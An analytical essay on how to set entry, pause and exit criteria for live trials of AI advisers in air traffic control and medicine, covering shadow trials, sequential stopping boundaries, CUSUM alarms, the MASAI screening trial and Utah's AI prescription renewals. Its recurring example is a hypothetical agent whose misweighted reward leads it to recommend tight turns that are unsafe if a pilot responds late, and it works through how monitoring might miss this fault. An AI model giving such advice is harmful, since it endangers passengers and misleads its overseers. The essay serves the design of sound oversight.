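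The agent with the misweighted reward recommended a tight turn that was safe only if the pilot responded promptly. Monitoring outcomes might not reveal that fault for months. An examiner who asked whether the turn allowed for a slow response could fail the agent at the first encounter, without waiting for a pilot to respond slowly or needing an explanation of the network. Expert assessment before a trial can therefore find some faults that monitoring during the trial would find late or not at all.

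### An examiner's judgement or a number

Expert judgement can depend on the expert, so Carvell and colleagues tested how closely instructors agreed. They used 19 half-hour recordings, some of human trainees and some of agents, and at least seven instructors scored each one independently. Spearman's rho, which compares the order in which two instructors rank the recordings, averaged 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, agreement fell far below both figures. The instructors were about as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring trainees.

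These figures shouldn't count as two separate confirmations, because they are nearly the same measurement. With seven or eight raters, a W of 0.64 implies an average rho of about 0.58 or 0.59. Both also measure agreement on ranking, so a strict instructor and a lenient one could rank every run identically and still disagree about which agents should pass. The researchers also calculated a statistic that penalises such differences, and found similar results. The agreement is good enough to separate strong performances from weak ones, but a borderline agent might pass with one assessor and fail with another. For entry to a live trial, it would be sensible to have several assessors and to decide beforehand what happens if they disagree.

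Numerical thresholds avoid this problem. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) lists measures that Project Bluebird's simulator can calculate while an agent works, including losses of separation, missed exit agreements, time spent outside the sector and estimated fuel burn. One measure, "technical safety", is meant to express the examiner's standard numerically. The simulator projects each aircraft forward with wide margins of uncertainty and checks that separation would hold without another instruction.

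A computer can apply such measures to the thousands of runs needed to show that a fault is rare. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, an agent must complete about 3,000 encounters in a row without it. That would take 150 days of live traffic at 20 encounters a day. A fast simulator could run them quickly, but the result would cover only the conditions it simulated.

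Keane and colleagues expect an agent to maintain separation at all times and to match experienced controllers on other measures "according to hypothesis testing". If this means only that a statistical test finds no significant difference, a weak agent can pass when it is assessed on only a few runs, because small samples rarely reveal differences. A better criterion sets the largest acceptable shortfall in advance, say two percentage points on exit agreements, and requires enough runs to rule out a larger one. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

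Numerical scores also become less useful as a check once developers train on them. Carvell and colleagues plan to turn instructors' feedback into numerical objectives and reward functions. This is a reasonable way to build a better agent, but if developers use the same formula to train the agent and to decide whether it can enter a trial, neither training nor the entry check will reveal gaps in the formula.

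Expert judgement has a different bias, towards methods that experts recognise. Assessors gave Falcon lower marks for controlling than Hawk because Falcon's paths were efficient but unusual, while Hawk's rules came from controllers. This bias might be unfair to a fully automatic system, but it seems right for an adviser, because a controller with a few seconds to judge a recommendation will find a familiar manoeuvre easier to check. The best arrangement is probably to require every agent to meet numerical minimums, and to let the assessors refuse agents that meet them.

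### Whether the simulator and the data are good enough

Carvell and colleagues also had to show that their digital twin reproduced the exam faithfully. If a simulated aircraft climbs faster than it should, a conflict that the examiners designed may never arise. The team took records of trainees' sessions on the college's own simulators, fed the same instructions into the twin and compared the resulting flight paths. Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the separation minimum in each direction, because errors within them were unlikely to change which aircraft were in conflict. In the three exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within the limits, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a mile or less.

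This is a sound entry criterion because people who know the work chose the limit for a stated reason. But it compares one simulator with another. The college's simulated aircraft fly predictably, whereas a real controller doesn't know an aircraft's exact weight or how quickly the pilot will respond.

For their twin of real airspace, Keane and colleagues separate accuracy, which is how closely the twin matches recorded data, from fidelity, which is how realistically it represents the airspace. A twin could predict every position well and still lack fidelity because it leaves something out. Theirs, for example, doesn't yet support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as meaning exactly that speed.

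Keane and colleagues' test of descending Boeing 737-800s shows how hard it can be to set a pass mark. Real descents vary, so the twin generates a range of them, and the researchers compare the two ranges. For descent time, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions was 0.158, which means that at the point where they differed most, the share of simulated descents that had finished was about 16 percentage points away from the real share. If the fastest simulated descent is paired with the fastest real one, and so on down to the slowest, the times differ by an average of 32 seconds. The researchers set no limit for either figure, and started from whether the distributions looked alike. The results are useful evidence, but they can't serve as an entry criterion until someone decides how large a gap is too large. In January 2026 the team was not yet claiming that the twin was good enough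 for its intended use.

Live data bring problems that tests on historical data can miss. Keane and colleagues describe an instruction to "descend when ready" that the operational system logs as "descend now". With historical data, the team can correct the label by checking the radar track for when the pilot started down. A live agent needs that information before it appears on the radar track. Similarly, historical simulations can use a reconstruction of the actual wind, while a live system has only the forecast.

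A team can turn these problems into criteria by running the live feed for some weeks before anyone relies on it. The team would measure how late the data arrive, compare them with the cleaned historical records for the same period, and check that a warning appears when the delay passes a set limit. The exchange between agent and twin should ideally take less than six seconds, the time between radar updates. The team also needs to define which traffic the system covers and test the alarm for anything else. Project Bluebird's twin excludes military, police and emergency flights, so a basic check is whether the agent's screen shows a warning when one enters the sector.

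### What a shadow trial can establish

A shadow trial tests the data and the system together on live traffic. Hospitals call this a silent trial. The model runs on the records of current patients, and the staff treating them don't see its results.

Silent trials work best for systems that make a diagnosis. If a model reads a scan as showing a tumour and a biopsy later finds one, the model was right, whether or not anyone saw its answer. Predictions are harder to score when treatment can change the outcome. A model may correctly warn that a patient is about to deteriorate, but if a nurse notices the same signs and acts, and the patient recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm. Recommendations are harder still to score, because nobody acts on them and there is no outcome to observe.

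Project Bluebird's planned shadow trial has this last problem, since its agent will direct digital aircraft that soon diverge from the real ones. The researchers could borrow a method that Keane and colleagues use to test their flight predictions. They predict from one instruction to the next, compare the result with what happened, and reset the digital aircraft to their true positions. In a shadow trial, the researchers could score each recommendation against the real traffic and then reset in the same way. This would keep the prediction errors small, but it would not test how the agent handles the results of its earlier decisions, so the trial would also need some long runs without resets.

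Karp and Iannotta reported that the equipment for the live feed was due to be in place by Easter 2025, ahead of a trial in 2026. By January 2026 the project had access to live data but was still developing the twin's ability to use it. No results from the trial appear to be public as of early December 2026.

Even without outcome data, a shadow trial can show whether the agent keeps running through a whole shift, how often traffic falls outside its limits, and how often its advice differs from the controllers' decisions. The team could also count how many times a proposed automatic cut-off would have suspended the agent. If it would have done so 40 times a day, the team should review the threshold before anyone depends on it.

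Controllers may catch less of the agent's bad advice in a supervised trial than their disagreements with it in a shadow trial suggest. Suppose the agent gives bad advice 100 times in a shadow trial, and in 95 of those cases the controllers, who can't see the advice, do the right thing. This doesn't mean they would catch 95% of its bad advice in a supervised trial, because they were working out the answer for themselves. Once a recommendation is on the screen, some of them will follow it, as doctors did in the experiments with planted errors.

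### Whether the people and procedures are ready

Simulator sessions with planted errors can show how controllers respond to bad recommendations. If they accept 8 of 40, the estimated acceptance rate is 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The oversight board can use the upper figure to estimate how many faulty clearances might get through before someone suspends the agent. Even 35% may be too low, because people who know they are being tested tend to be more alert than they would be in the fourth hour of a quiet shift.

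Staff also need to show that they can carry on without the system. A halt is only safe if the controller can take over a full sector with no recommendations on the screen, so the rehearsal should be unannounced and use heavy simulated traffic. The team can time how long the agent's advice stays on the screen after the decision to suspend it, then ask the controller to describe the traffic. Someone should also check that notice of the halt reached everyone who was supposed to get it.

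Each power, such as the power to suspend the agent, needs a named holder and a deputy for every session. If the only person who can suspend the agent is a safety officer who works weekdays, nobody can halt the trial on a Saturday.

Keane and colleagues draw on guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency for what logs should do. Logs should build up during the run, contain whatever is needed to identify deviations, and be easy to retrieve for those who need them. A good test is to pick an old recommendation at random and ask someone outside the engineering team to find out what the traffic was, which version of the agent was running and what the controller did. The logs aren't ready if that person needs a week and an engineer's help to do this.

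### Limiting exposure instead of proving competence

Operation Blue Skies, in which AI forecasts help North Atlantic flights avoid leaving lasting vapour trails, or contrails, shows how a trial can begin while the system's competence is still in doubt. Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026) had already tested contrail avoidance in a randomised trial with American Airlines. But in Imperial College London's *World’s first trial to test if flightpath changes could cut aviation’s climate*, Sebastian Eastham, one of the evaluators, says it is still a "big question" whether forecasts are accurate enough, far enough ahead, to route flights by. Operation Blue Skies is meant to answer that question, so it can't require proof of the forecasts' accuracy before it starts.

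The consortium instead limits the effects of a bad forecast. It will keep altitude changes to about 2,000 feet and, according to GreenAir News, run each test day for only seven to eight hours. Controllers will move an aircraft only if it is safe and operationally feasible.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the harm the trial could do. Hodgson and Langermann (2026), in *Operation Blue Skies*, expect about 10,000 flights a year to pass through the airspace during trial hours. Hodgson, Google's technical lead on the project, told the Associated Press that diverting 1% to 5% of flights would be enough to show a statistically significant reduction in contrails (McDermott, 2026, *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths*). That is 100 to 500 flights a winter. NATS estimates that each would burn about 100 kilograms of extra fuel on average. If every forecast were useless,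 the trial would therefore waste at most about 50 tonnes of fuel a winter, and any contrails the diversions happened to create would add some warming.

The sources differ on the number of test days. AIN's *North Atlantic Airspace-Scale Contrail Trial Underway* (2026) gives about 30 across both winters, while ATI gives 20 to 40 in each winter. ATI's figure fits the traffic better. *Operation Blue Skies*, from Contrails.org, a non-profit partner in the trial, gives the traffic as over 1,000 flights a day. That is about 330 flights in eight hours, so 10,000 flights would take around 30 days each winter.

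A trial can also expose too few cases to give an answer, which inconveniences people, and perhaps puts them at risk, for nothing. Jet Zero Taskforce's *A Strategic Framework for UK Contrail Impact Mitigation* found that contrail trials around the world had been too small and had neglected the North Atlantic. Entry conditions should therefore include a calculation of how many cases the trial needs and a cap on how many it may affect. Blue Skies can keep both numbers low because a few flights seem to cause most of the contrail warming. Imperial researchers found in 2020 that changing the altitude of fewer than 2% of flights could cut this warming by 59%.

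None of this would justify trialling an unproven agent that advises on separation between aircraft, because one piece of wrong advice, if accepted, could be catastrophic even in a trial that affects few flights.

Blue Skies also has unresolved readiness questions. The partners have announced how they will divide the work but not who can call off a test day, although NATS presumably can, since its controllers give the instructions. Airlines will know the start and end dates of each trial, but crews won't know when a change of height is for contrail avoidance. This is normal practice, because NATS often gives instructions without reasons. But a pilot who reports turbulence or a fuel problem after such a change can't connect it to the trial, so that connection will have to be made from the logs.

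Independent evaluation also needs to be settled before the first test day. Marc Stettler, who leads Imperial's part of it, co-wrote Sankar and colleagues' paper with Google researchers and belonged to the taskforce group that recommended large UK trials. Such overlaps are a good reason to publish the method of analysis before there are any results, though they are common in a small field and are not evidence of bias.

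The first trial window runs from about November 2026 to February 2027. The flights were still to come when the University of Cambridge republished ATI's announcement in mid-September, and as of early December the partners do not appear to have announced whether any test day has taken place.

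## When a trial should stop, pause or end

Exit criteria, like entry criteria, should be written down before the trial starts. Otherwise, a team that has spent years on an agent may discount its first bad week, or treat one good month as enough to put it into service. Most methods for setting exit criteria come from medicine, where researchers have argued for decades about when to end a trial early.

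### Four kinds of exit

*Decisions About Early Termination* (Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues) gives three reasons for ending a trial early: harm, futility and benefit. A trial can also end by finishing as planned. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives a real example of a trial stopped early for each reason.

Investigators stop a trial for harm when the evidence suggests that the risks outweigh the likely benefits. The EARLY trial tested atabecestat, a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease before symptoms appear. The investigators ended the trial after enrolling 557 of a planned 1,650 people because some participants' liver enzymes had risen dangerously. In an air traffic trial, the equivalent would be evidence that controllers kept aircraft apart less safely with the agent's advice than without it.

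Futility means the trial is unlikely to answer its question. The SHINE trial compared intensive with standard control of blood sugar after a stroke. Its investigators stopped it after 1,151 of the planned 1,400 patients, when a significant difference between the groups had become very unlikely. A good outcome occurred in 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard group.

A common test for futility is "conditional power", the chance that the trial will succeed given the results so far and an assumption about the rest. Trials often count as futile when this falls below 10% or 20%. Suppose an air traffic agent passes if it misses no more than 20 of 1,000 exit agreements, and it has missed 15 of the first 500, so it can miss only five more. If it keeps missing 3%, its chance of passing is well under 1%. Even if its miss rate falls to 2%, the chance is only about 7%.

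Trials of AI advisers can also become futile in ways that drug trials seldom do. If controllers ignore nearly every recommendation, the trial can't measure the effect of following the advice. If engineers replace the agent halfway through, there may be too few cases to evaluate either version.

A trial stops for benefit when one option has done so well that it would be wrong to withhold it from the comparison group. A Brazilian trial of thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot after a stroke, planned to enrol 690 patients. At the first interim analysis, after 174 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up, the result had crossed the limit set in advance, so the investigators stopped enrolment.

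Planned completion means the trial reaches its intended size or date and the team compares the results with a target fixed at the start. A completed trial can still fail. Completing one stage can also allow the trial to move to a less supervised one, and Utah has set up its pilot of AI prescription renewals this way.

During a pause, users stop seeing the system's advice while someone investigates, and the trial may or may not resume. The criteria should state which events cause a pause and which end the trial, because people will hesitate to report a concern if the only possible response is to end it.

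### One event or a rate

Under a single-event rule, one breach halts the trial. For example, an air traffic trial might pause whenever two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation after a controller has accepted the agent's advice. The rule requires no statistical analysis, and the safety officer can act on it within minutes.

A rule that stops a trial after a single event works only for events that almost never happen without the AI. Suppose the agent makes 200 recommendations a day for eight weeks, or 11,200 in all. If an event occurs once in 100,000 cases without any AI, the rule has about an 11% chance of halting the trial even if the agent is harmless. If the event occurs once in 1,000 cases, the trial will probably halt in its first week. After a few such halts, staff will start to treat the rule as a nuisance.

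More common problems need a rate rule, which halts the trial when they become too frequent. A controller learns little about the agent from one clumsy recommendation, but if 3% of recommendations are unsafe when the board had accepted 1%, that is a reason to stop. However, a handful of cases is too few to distinguish these rates reliably. In 100 recommendations, an agent with a true rate of 1% will produce two or more unsafe ones about a quarter of the time.

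### What a clean record shows

Boards often have to interpret a record with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and it is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n.

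An agent that has handled 1,120 converging encounters without a failure may still have a failure rate of up to 3/1,120, or about one in 370. The agent with the misweighted reward made tight turns that were unsafe when a pilot responded late, which happened once in 1,000 encounters, so eight weeks without a failure would not rule out that fault. One failure in n encounters raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

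The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug safety. If only 60 of the 1,120 encounters took place at night, the upper limit for night work is 5%. An oversight board that extends the trial to night shifts because of the overall figure would be relying on daytime evidence.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Someone who reviews only the encounters that controllers reported hasn't examined 1,120 cases. In practice, the encounters are also unlikely to be independent. Forty encounters during one afternoon of thunderstorms have a lot in common, so they provide less information than 40 spread over a month.

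### Looking at the results more than once

When a trial compares cases with and without AI advice, the board needs to know whether a difference could be due to chance. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the advice had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. They therefore accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time they test a system that makes no difference.

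That 5% applies to one test. A board that tests the growing data five times, and stops the first time p falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. The chance would be 23% if the five tests used entirely separate data, but it is lower here because each test includes the data from earlier ones. Ten tests raise it to nearly 20%. With a live dashboard and no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain eventually. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson published a short table for doctors showing how repeated testing raises the risk. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe it as a turning point in making the problem widely understood.

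Ciolino and colleagues show how this happens with a simulated trial of two treatments that both succeed 30% of the time. With 143 people in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other 29 (p = 0.042), so a team that stopped then would have announced an effect that did not exist. By the end, with about 355 people in each group, the gap was still 16 successes, but p had risen to 0.212.

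Requiring stronger evidence at each look at the data keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5% over the whole trial. The Pocock boundary uses the same stricter threshold every time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts with an extremely strict threshold and relaxes it as data accumulate.

The table gives the thresholds from *Sequential methods and trial protocols* for five evenly spaced looks at the data. The numbers in brackets show roughly how many more errors one group must have than the other to cross the boundary in an invented trial. In that trial, controllers handle 5,000 encounters with the agent's advice and 5,000 without, and make errors in about 2% of encounters in each group.

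| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 (13) | 0.0158 (16) | 0.000005 (29) |
| 2 | 0.05 (18) | 0.0158 (22) | 0.0013 (29) |
| 3 | 0.05 (22) | 0.0158 (27) | 0.0085 (29) |
| 4 | 0.05 (25) | 0.0158 (31) | 0.0228 (29) |
| 5 | 0.05 (28) | 0.0158 (34) | 0.0417 (29) |

O'Brien–Fleming in effect requires the same lead, 29 errors, at every look. At the first look each group would have only about 20 errors, so a lead of 29 would take a split of something like 35 to 6. At the last look, the requirement is only slightly stricter than with a single test. Pocock makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end needs a lead of 34.

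Planned early looks at the data require few extra patients under the O'Brien–Fleming rule. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol of a French trial on when to start dialysis in intensive care, raised the number of patients from 546 to 560 to allow for two early looks. Some trials use the simpler Haybittle–Peto rule, which requires p below 0.001 to stop at any early look and leaves the threshold for the final test at about 0.05.

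These boundaries suit a board that meets a few times during a trial to compare two groups, but not a safety officer who receives new cases every hour and wants to know whether the agent has recently got worse.

### A running total for unsafe advice

The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from factory quality control, works better for continuous monitoring. Hospitals already use it to monitor surgeons. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, then keeps a running total that rises with each failure and falls slightly with each success.

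For example, a team might set 1% as the acceptable rate of unsafe advice and 3% as the unacceptable rate. With the formula in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, each unsafe recommendation adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, to a running total, and each safe one adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.02. The total starts at zero and never falls below it. The team sets the alarm at a total of 3.

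An unsafe recommendation is three times as likely from an agent with a 3% rate as from one with a 1% rate, and a safe recommendation is slightly less likely. Adding the logarithms of these ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios, so a total of 3 means that the recent run of cases is about e³, or 20, times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one.

Suppose the total is at zero when the agent gives unsafe advice, and two more unsafe recommendations follow with 14 safe ones in between.

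| Recommendations | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First unsafe | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| Six safe | −0.12 | 0.98 |
| Second unsafe | +1.10 | 2.07 |
| Eight safe | −0.16 | 1.91 |
| Third unsafe | +1.10 | 3.01 (alarm) |

Three unsafe recommendations trigger the alarm if at most 14 safe ones fall between the first and the third, in any order. With 15, the total reaches only 2.99. These figures use unrounded weights, since rounding them to 1.10 and 0.02 would wrongly allow 15. After a single unsafe recommendation, 54 safe ones bring the total back to zero, so the unsafe one no longer counts towards an alarm.

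The floor at zero prevents the agent's past good performance from delaying the alarm. Without it, the total would drift down to about −9 over 1,000 recommendations at the acceptable rate of unsafe advice. If the agent then developed a fault, it would have to give at least 12 pieces of unsafe advice before the alarm went off.

This rule produces false alarms. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains that the choice of alarm level is a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting poor performance quickly. With the alarm level at 3, an agent whose rate of unsafe advice stays at 1% triggers a false alarm about once every 2,700 recommendations on average. An agent at 3% triggers the alarm after about 190, having given five or six pieces of unsafe advice. At 200 recommendations a day, that means a false alarm about every two weeks for the first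 agent and detection within about a day for the second. Raising the alarm level to 5 cuts false alarms to fewer than one in 20,000 recommendations, but detection then takes about 335 recommendations.

A false alarm every fortnight may be tolerable if it leads to a two-hour review, but not if it pauses the trial for a month. The team should therefore choose the alarm threshold and the response together.

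The rule also depends on someone classifying every recommendation as safe or unsafe, and on the standard that person uses. Suppose 20 of the agent's 200 daily recommendations are the tight turns produced by the misweighted reward. If the assessor counts as unsafe only cases in which aircraft came too close, the fault adds 1.10 to the total about once in 50 days, and the alarm does not go off. If the assessor applies the examiners' standard, under which a turn is unsafe when it relies on a prompt response, the alarm will almost certainly go off on the first day.

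### A real example: breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used several of these methods together. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the trial, software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score when they decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software was therefore a decision-support system for recall, but its score alone determined whether a second radiologist read the images.

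The obvious danger of single reading was that it would miss cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a safety analysis planned for when 80,000 women had enrolled. The screening programme normally found about five cancers per 1,000 women, and the investigators could halt the trial if the rate in the AI group was three per 1,000 or lower.

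The 80,000th woman enrolled in late July 2022. The investigators waited six weeks so that women recalled for tests could have them, then extracted the data on 12 September. They had a preliminary result about a week later and continued the trial. Radiologists had found 244 cancers among 39,996 women with AI (6.1 per 1,000) and 203 among 40,024 without it (5.1 per 1,000). In both groups, 1.5% of the women screened were recalled but turned out not to have cancer. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

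This exit rule was properly planned and worked as intended, but it was lenient. If radiologists in the AI group had found 3.1 cancers per 1,000 women, the trial would have stayed above its limit while missing nearly two in five of the cancers that screening normally finds. The formal analysis also came late. Lång and colleagues chose 80,000 women to have more than an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of three per 1,000 from five. By the usual formula, about 33,000 women would have been enough for an 80% chance. If enrolment continued at its average pace, about 9,000 more women joined between late July and September, while the investigators waited for the result.

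Throughout the trial, the clinic checked that the overall recall rate did not drop below the 2.1% recorded before the trial, because radiologists who recall fewer women may be finding fewer cancers. This gave a faster signal than counting cancers, since recalls are known within days and confirming a cancer takes weeks. However, "overall" suggests that the rate combined both groups, so a fall confined to the AI group would look half as large.

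The safety analysis could not show whether AI support was better. The difference in detection had a p-value of 0.052, and *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it only as evidence that detection had not declined. Detecting more cancers isn't always good. The AI group had 60 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group, and some of these might never have caused harm.

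The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Under its entry in the public trial register, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial succeeds if the rate in the AI group is no more than 20% higher than in the group screened without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the results for 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial succeeded because the upper end of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20.

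Screening with AI support also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%. The confidence interval for the 12% fall in interval cancers runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it does not support ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which presents the fall as an effect of AI. The trial did establish that interval cancers were not much more common with AI, as its criterion required.

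### Should harm need less proof than benefit?

Many people would stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would require to conclude that the system is beneficial. The main reason is that people go on working as they did before if a board wrongly concludes that an AI adviser is harmful, but a wrong finding of benefit could lead the organisation to install it in every control room or clinic and not run another comparison for years. Another reason is that some of the people at risk, such as the passengers in the air traffic trial, did not agree to take part and cannot leave.

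A looser standard for harm also adds only a modest risk of stopping a trial by mistake. If a board tests the results five times at the 5% level without correction, the risk of a false alarm is 14%, but about half of those false alarms would favour the AI system. A board that uses the O'Brien–Fleming boundary for benefit, and stops for harm whenever p is below 0.05 and the AI group is doing worse, therefore has about a 7% chance of halting a system that makes no difference.

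However, an organisation that abandons a useful system also causes harm, though nobody will be able to identify the people affected. The evidence of harm may also be skewed. Morain and colleagues warn that researchers who have more contact with one group may record more problems in that group simply because they hear about more. This is likely in a trial of an AI adviser, which may look worse than an unaided controller because the team logs and reviews all its recommendations, while nobody examines the controller's decisions as closely.

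Ciolino and colleagues add that a safety result means little without some idea of the benefit. Patients with a fatal disease may accept side effects that a healthy person would not. By that reasoning, a trial of a diagnostic tool for a disease that doctors often miss should tolerate more risk than a trial of an agent that saves airlines a little fuel, so no single p-value threshold can suit both.

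Setting different standards for pausing and ending a trial resolves much of the disagreement about when to stop. A pause of a few days disrupts little, so weak evidence should be enough to justify one. Ending the trial means losing everything the organisation hoped to learn, and that decision can wait until someone has checked whether the harm is real. This approach works only if pauses are short and routine, and if the trial restarts only when someone decides it should.

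### What early stopping costs

A trial that stops early has fewer cases, so its estimates are less precise. For example, if MASAI had ended with the 80,000 women in its safety analysis, and interval cancers had occurred at the same rates, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.24 instead of 1.18. That is above the limit of 1.20, so the trial would have failed to show what it set out to show.

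Trials that stop early for benefit also tend to exaggerate it, because results fluctuate around the true effect and are most likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has inflated them. The Brazilian thrombectomy trial seems to have avoided this problem. When the investigators added patients who had enrolled before the halt, the odds ratio for a better outcome barely changed, from 2.24 to 2.28. But only 47 of the 221 patients in the final analysis had not been included in the first result.

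Penn State's *Treatment Effects Monitoring; Safety Monitoring* lists other reasons to continue a trial, including the chance to study subgroups and secondary outcomes. For an AI adviser, the most important of these is probably the chance to detect rare failures. Under the 3/n rule, if a trial stops after a quarter of its planned cases with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is four times as high as if it had finished with none. Some problems also take time to develop. A trial that ends while everybody is still alert will miss over-reliance, for example. Lång and colleagues note that radiologists may come to rely too much on AI-supported reading if studies show it to be safe.

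Stopping early for benefit is therefore seldom a good idea for a system that advises on safety. Suppose the air traffic agent saves so much fuel in its first month that the result crosses an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. The board would then know that the agent saves fuel, but it would have learned almost nothing more about late pilots. Early success may not speed up adoption either, since Morain and colleagues observe that health systems also consider cost and competing priorities before introducing a new service.

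A team that stops a trial because of harm can keep collecting data. When the EARLY investigators halted atabecestat, they followed the participants for another six months without the drug. An air traffic team can similarly return to a shadow trial, so that the engineers can still see how the agent behaves.

### Setting limits without a precedent

MASAI's investigators could base their limits on years of screening records. A team running the first trial of a learning agent in a control room has no such records of earlier agents, but it knows or can find out how people perform the same task without the agent. It can have assessors classify several thousand ordinary clearances by the standard they will later apply to the agent's advice. If 1% of controllers' clearances fall short of that standard, the team can defend 1% as the acceptable rate for the agent.

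Comparing a trial's rate of harm with old records is risky because, as Ciolino and colleagues warn, the rate may have changed for reasons unrelated to the trial. They recommend comparing against a group that receives standard care at the same time. In MASAI, each radiologist rolled a die before a reading session to decide which group's images to read. An air traffic team could similarly choose at random which sessions have the agent switched on. A stormy month would then affect sessions with and without the agent, so the board would not blame the agent for the effects of the weather.

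The unacceptable rate is a judgement about harm, which the team can't derive from statistics. The team can work backwards from the harm it is willing to risk. Suppose the board will tolerate no more than one accepted piece of unsafe advice a day, the agent makes 200 recommendations a day and controllers accept a third of the unsafe ones. The agent can then give up to three pieces of unsafe advice a day, a rate of 1.5%. If the board finds even that alarming, it should reduce the number of recommendations or decline to run the trial. Distinguishing 1.5% from 1% takes far more cases than distinguishing 3% from 1%, so the trial may be too small to enforce a strict limit.

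During the shadow trial, the team can count false alarms and also insert artificial faults into the records to measure how long its rules take to detect them. Limits set elsewhere may not transfer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 live cases at 12 UK sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset its thresholds because the data differed from the earlier records.

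Some of the first limits will turn out to be wrong, so the plan should set a date for revising them and bar anyone from loosening a limit while the trial is in breach of it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to an international standard for reporting trials, says researchers should explain any interim analyses and stopping rules. Publishing the limits before the trial would let outsiders check whether anyone had changed them without saying so.

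Ciolino and colleagues argue that stopping boundaries should guide an independent board, not bind it, because the board may know things that the statistics leave out, such as the results of another trial. That is sensible when a trial might stop for benefit or futility, since a few more weeks of data rarely hurt anyone. But a breach of separation, or a CUSUM alarm in a busy sector, should pause the trial automatically. The board can use its discretion afterwards, when aircraft are no longer at immediate risk.

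## Moving from full human review to spot checks

A stage gate is a decision point at which evidence from one stage of a trial determines whether the next, less supervised stage may start. A complete gate specifies how many cases the team must collect, what it will measure, what result is good enough, who decides, and what happens if the result falls short.

Utah is running a trial that depends on two such gates. Doctronic, a US health technology company, has an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. If the trial goes well, the AI will eventually renew prescriptions by itself, and doctors will check a small sample afterwards.

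Once the chatbot can send renewals to a pharmacy by itself, it is no longer a decision-support system. The decision to move to that stage therefore needs evidence of how the AI performs alone, which is hard to get while doctors check everything it does.

### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, but the Office can offer companies temporary relief from state rules to test AI products. Under this agreement, Utah's licensing division takes no action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them.

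The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The original list of drugs the AI may renew has 192 entries, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

To request a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent medical events. It either recommends renewal or escalates the request to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

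Before the chatbot discusses the request, Doctronic must tell the patient who it is, that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share their data, and how to complain to the Office. The patient has to acknowledge these disclosures. They don't have to include whether a doctor will check the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, although this changes between phases and many patients would want to know.

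Doctronic must also report to the Office every month. The reports cover how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, how often the doctor agreed, and any complaints. They include redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of from a renewal.

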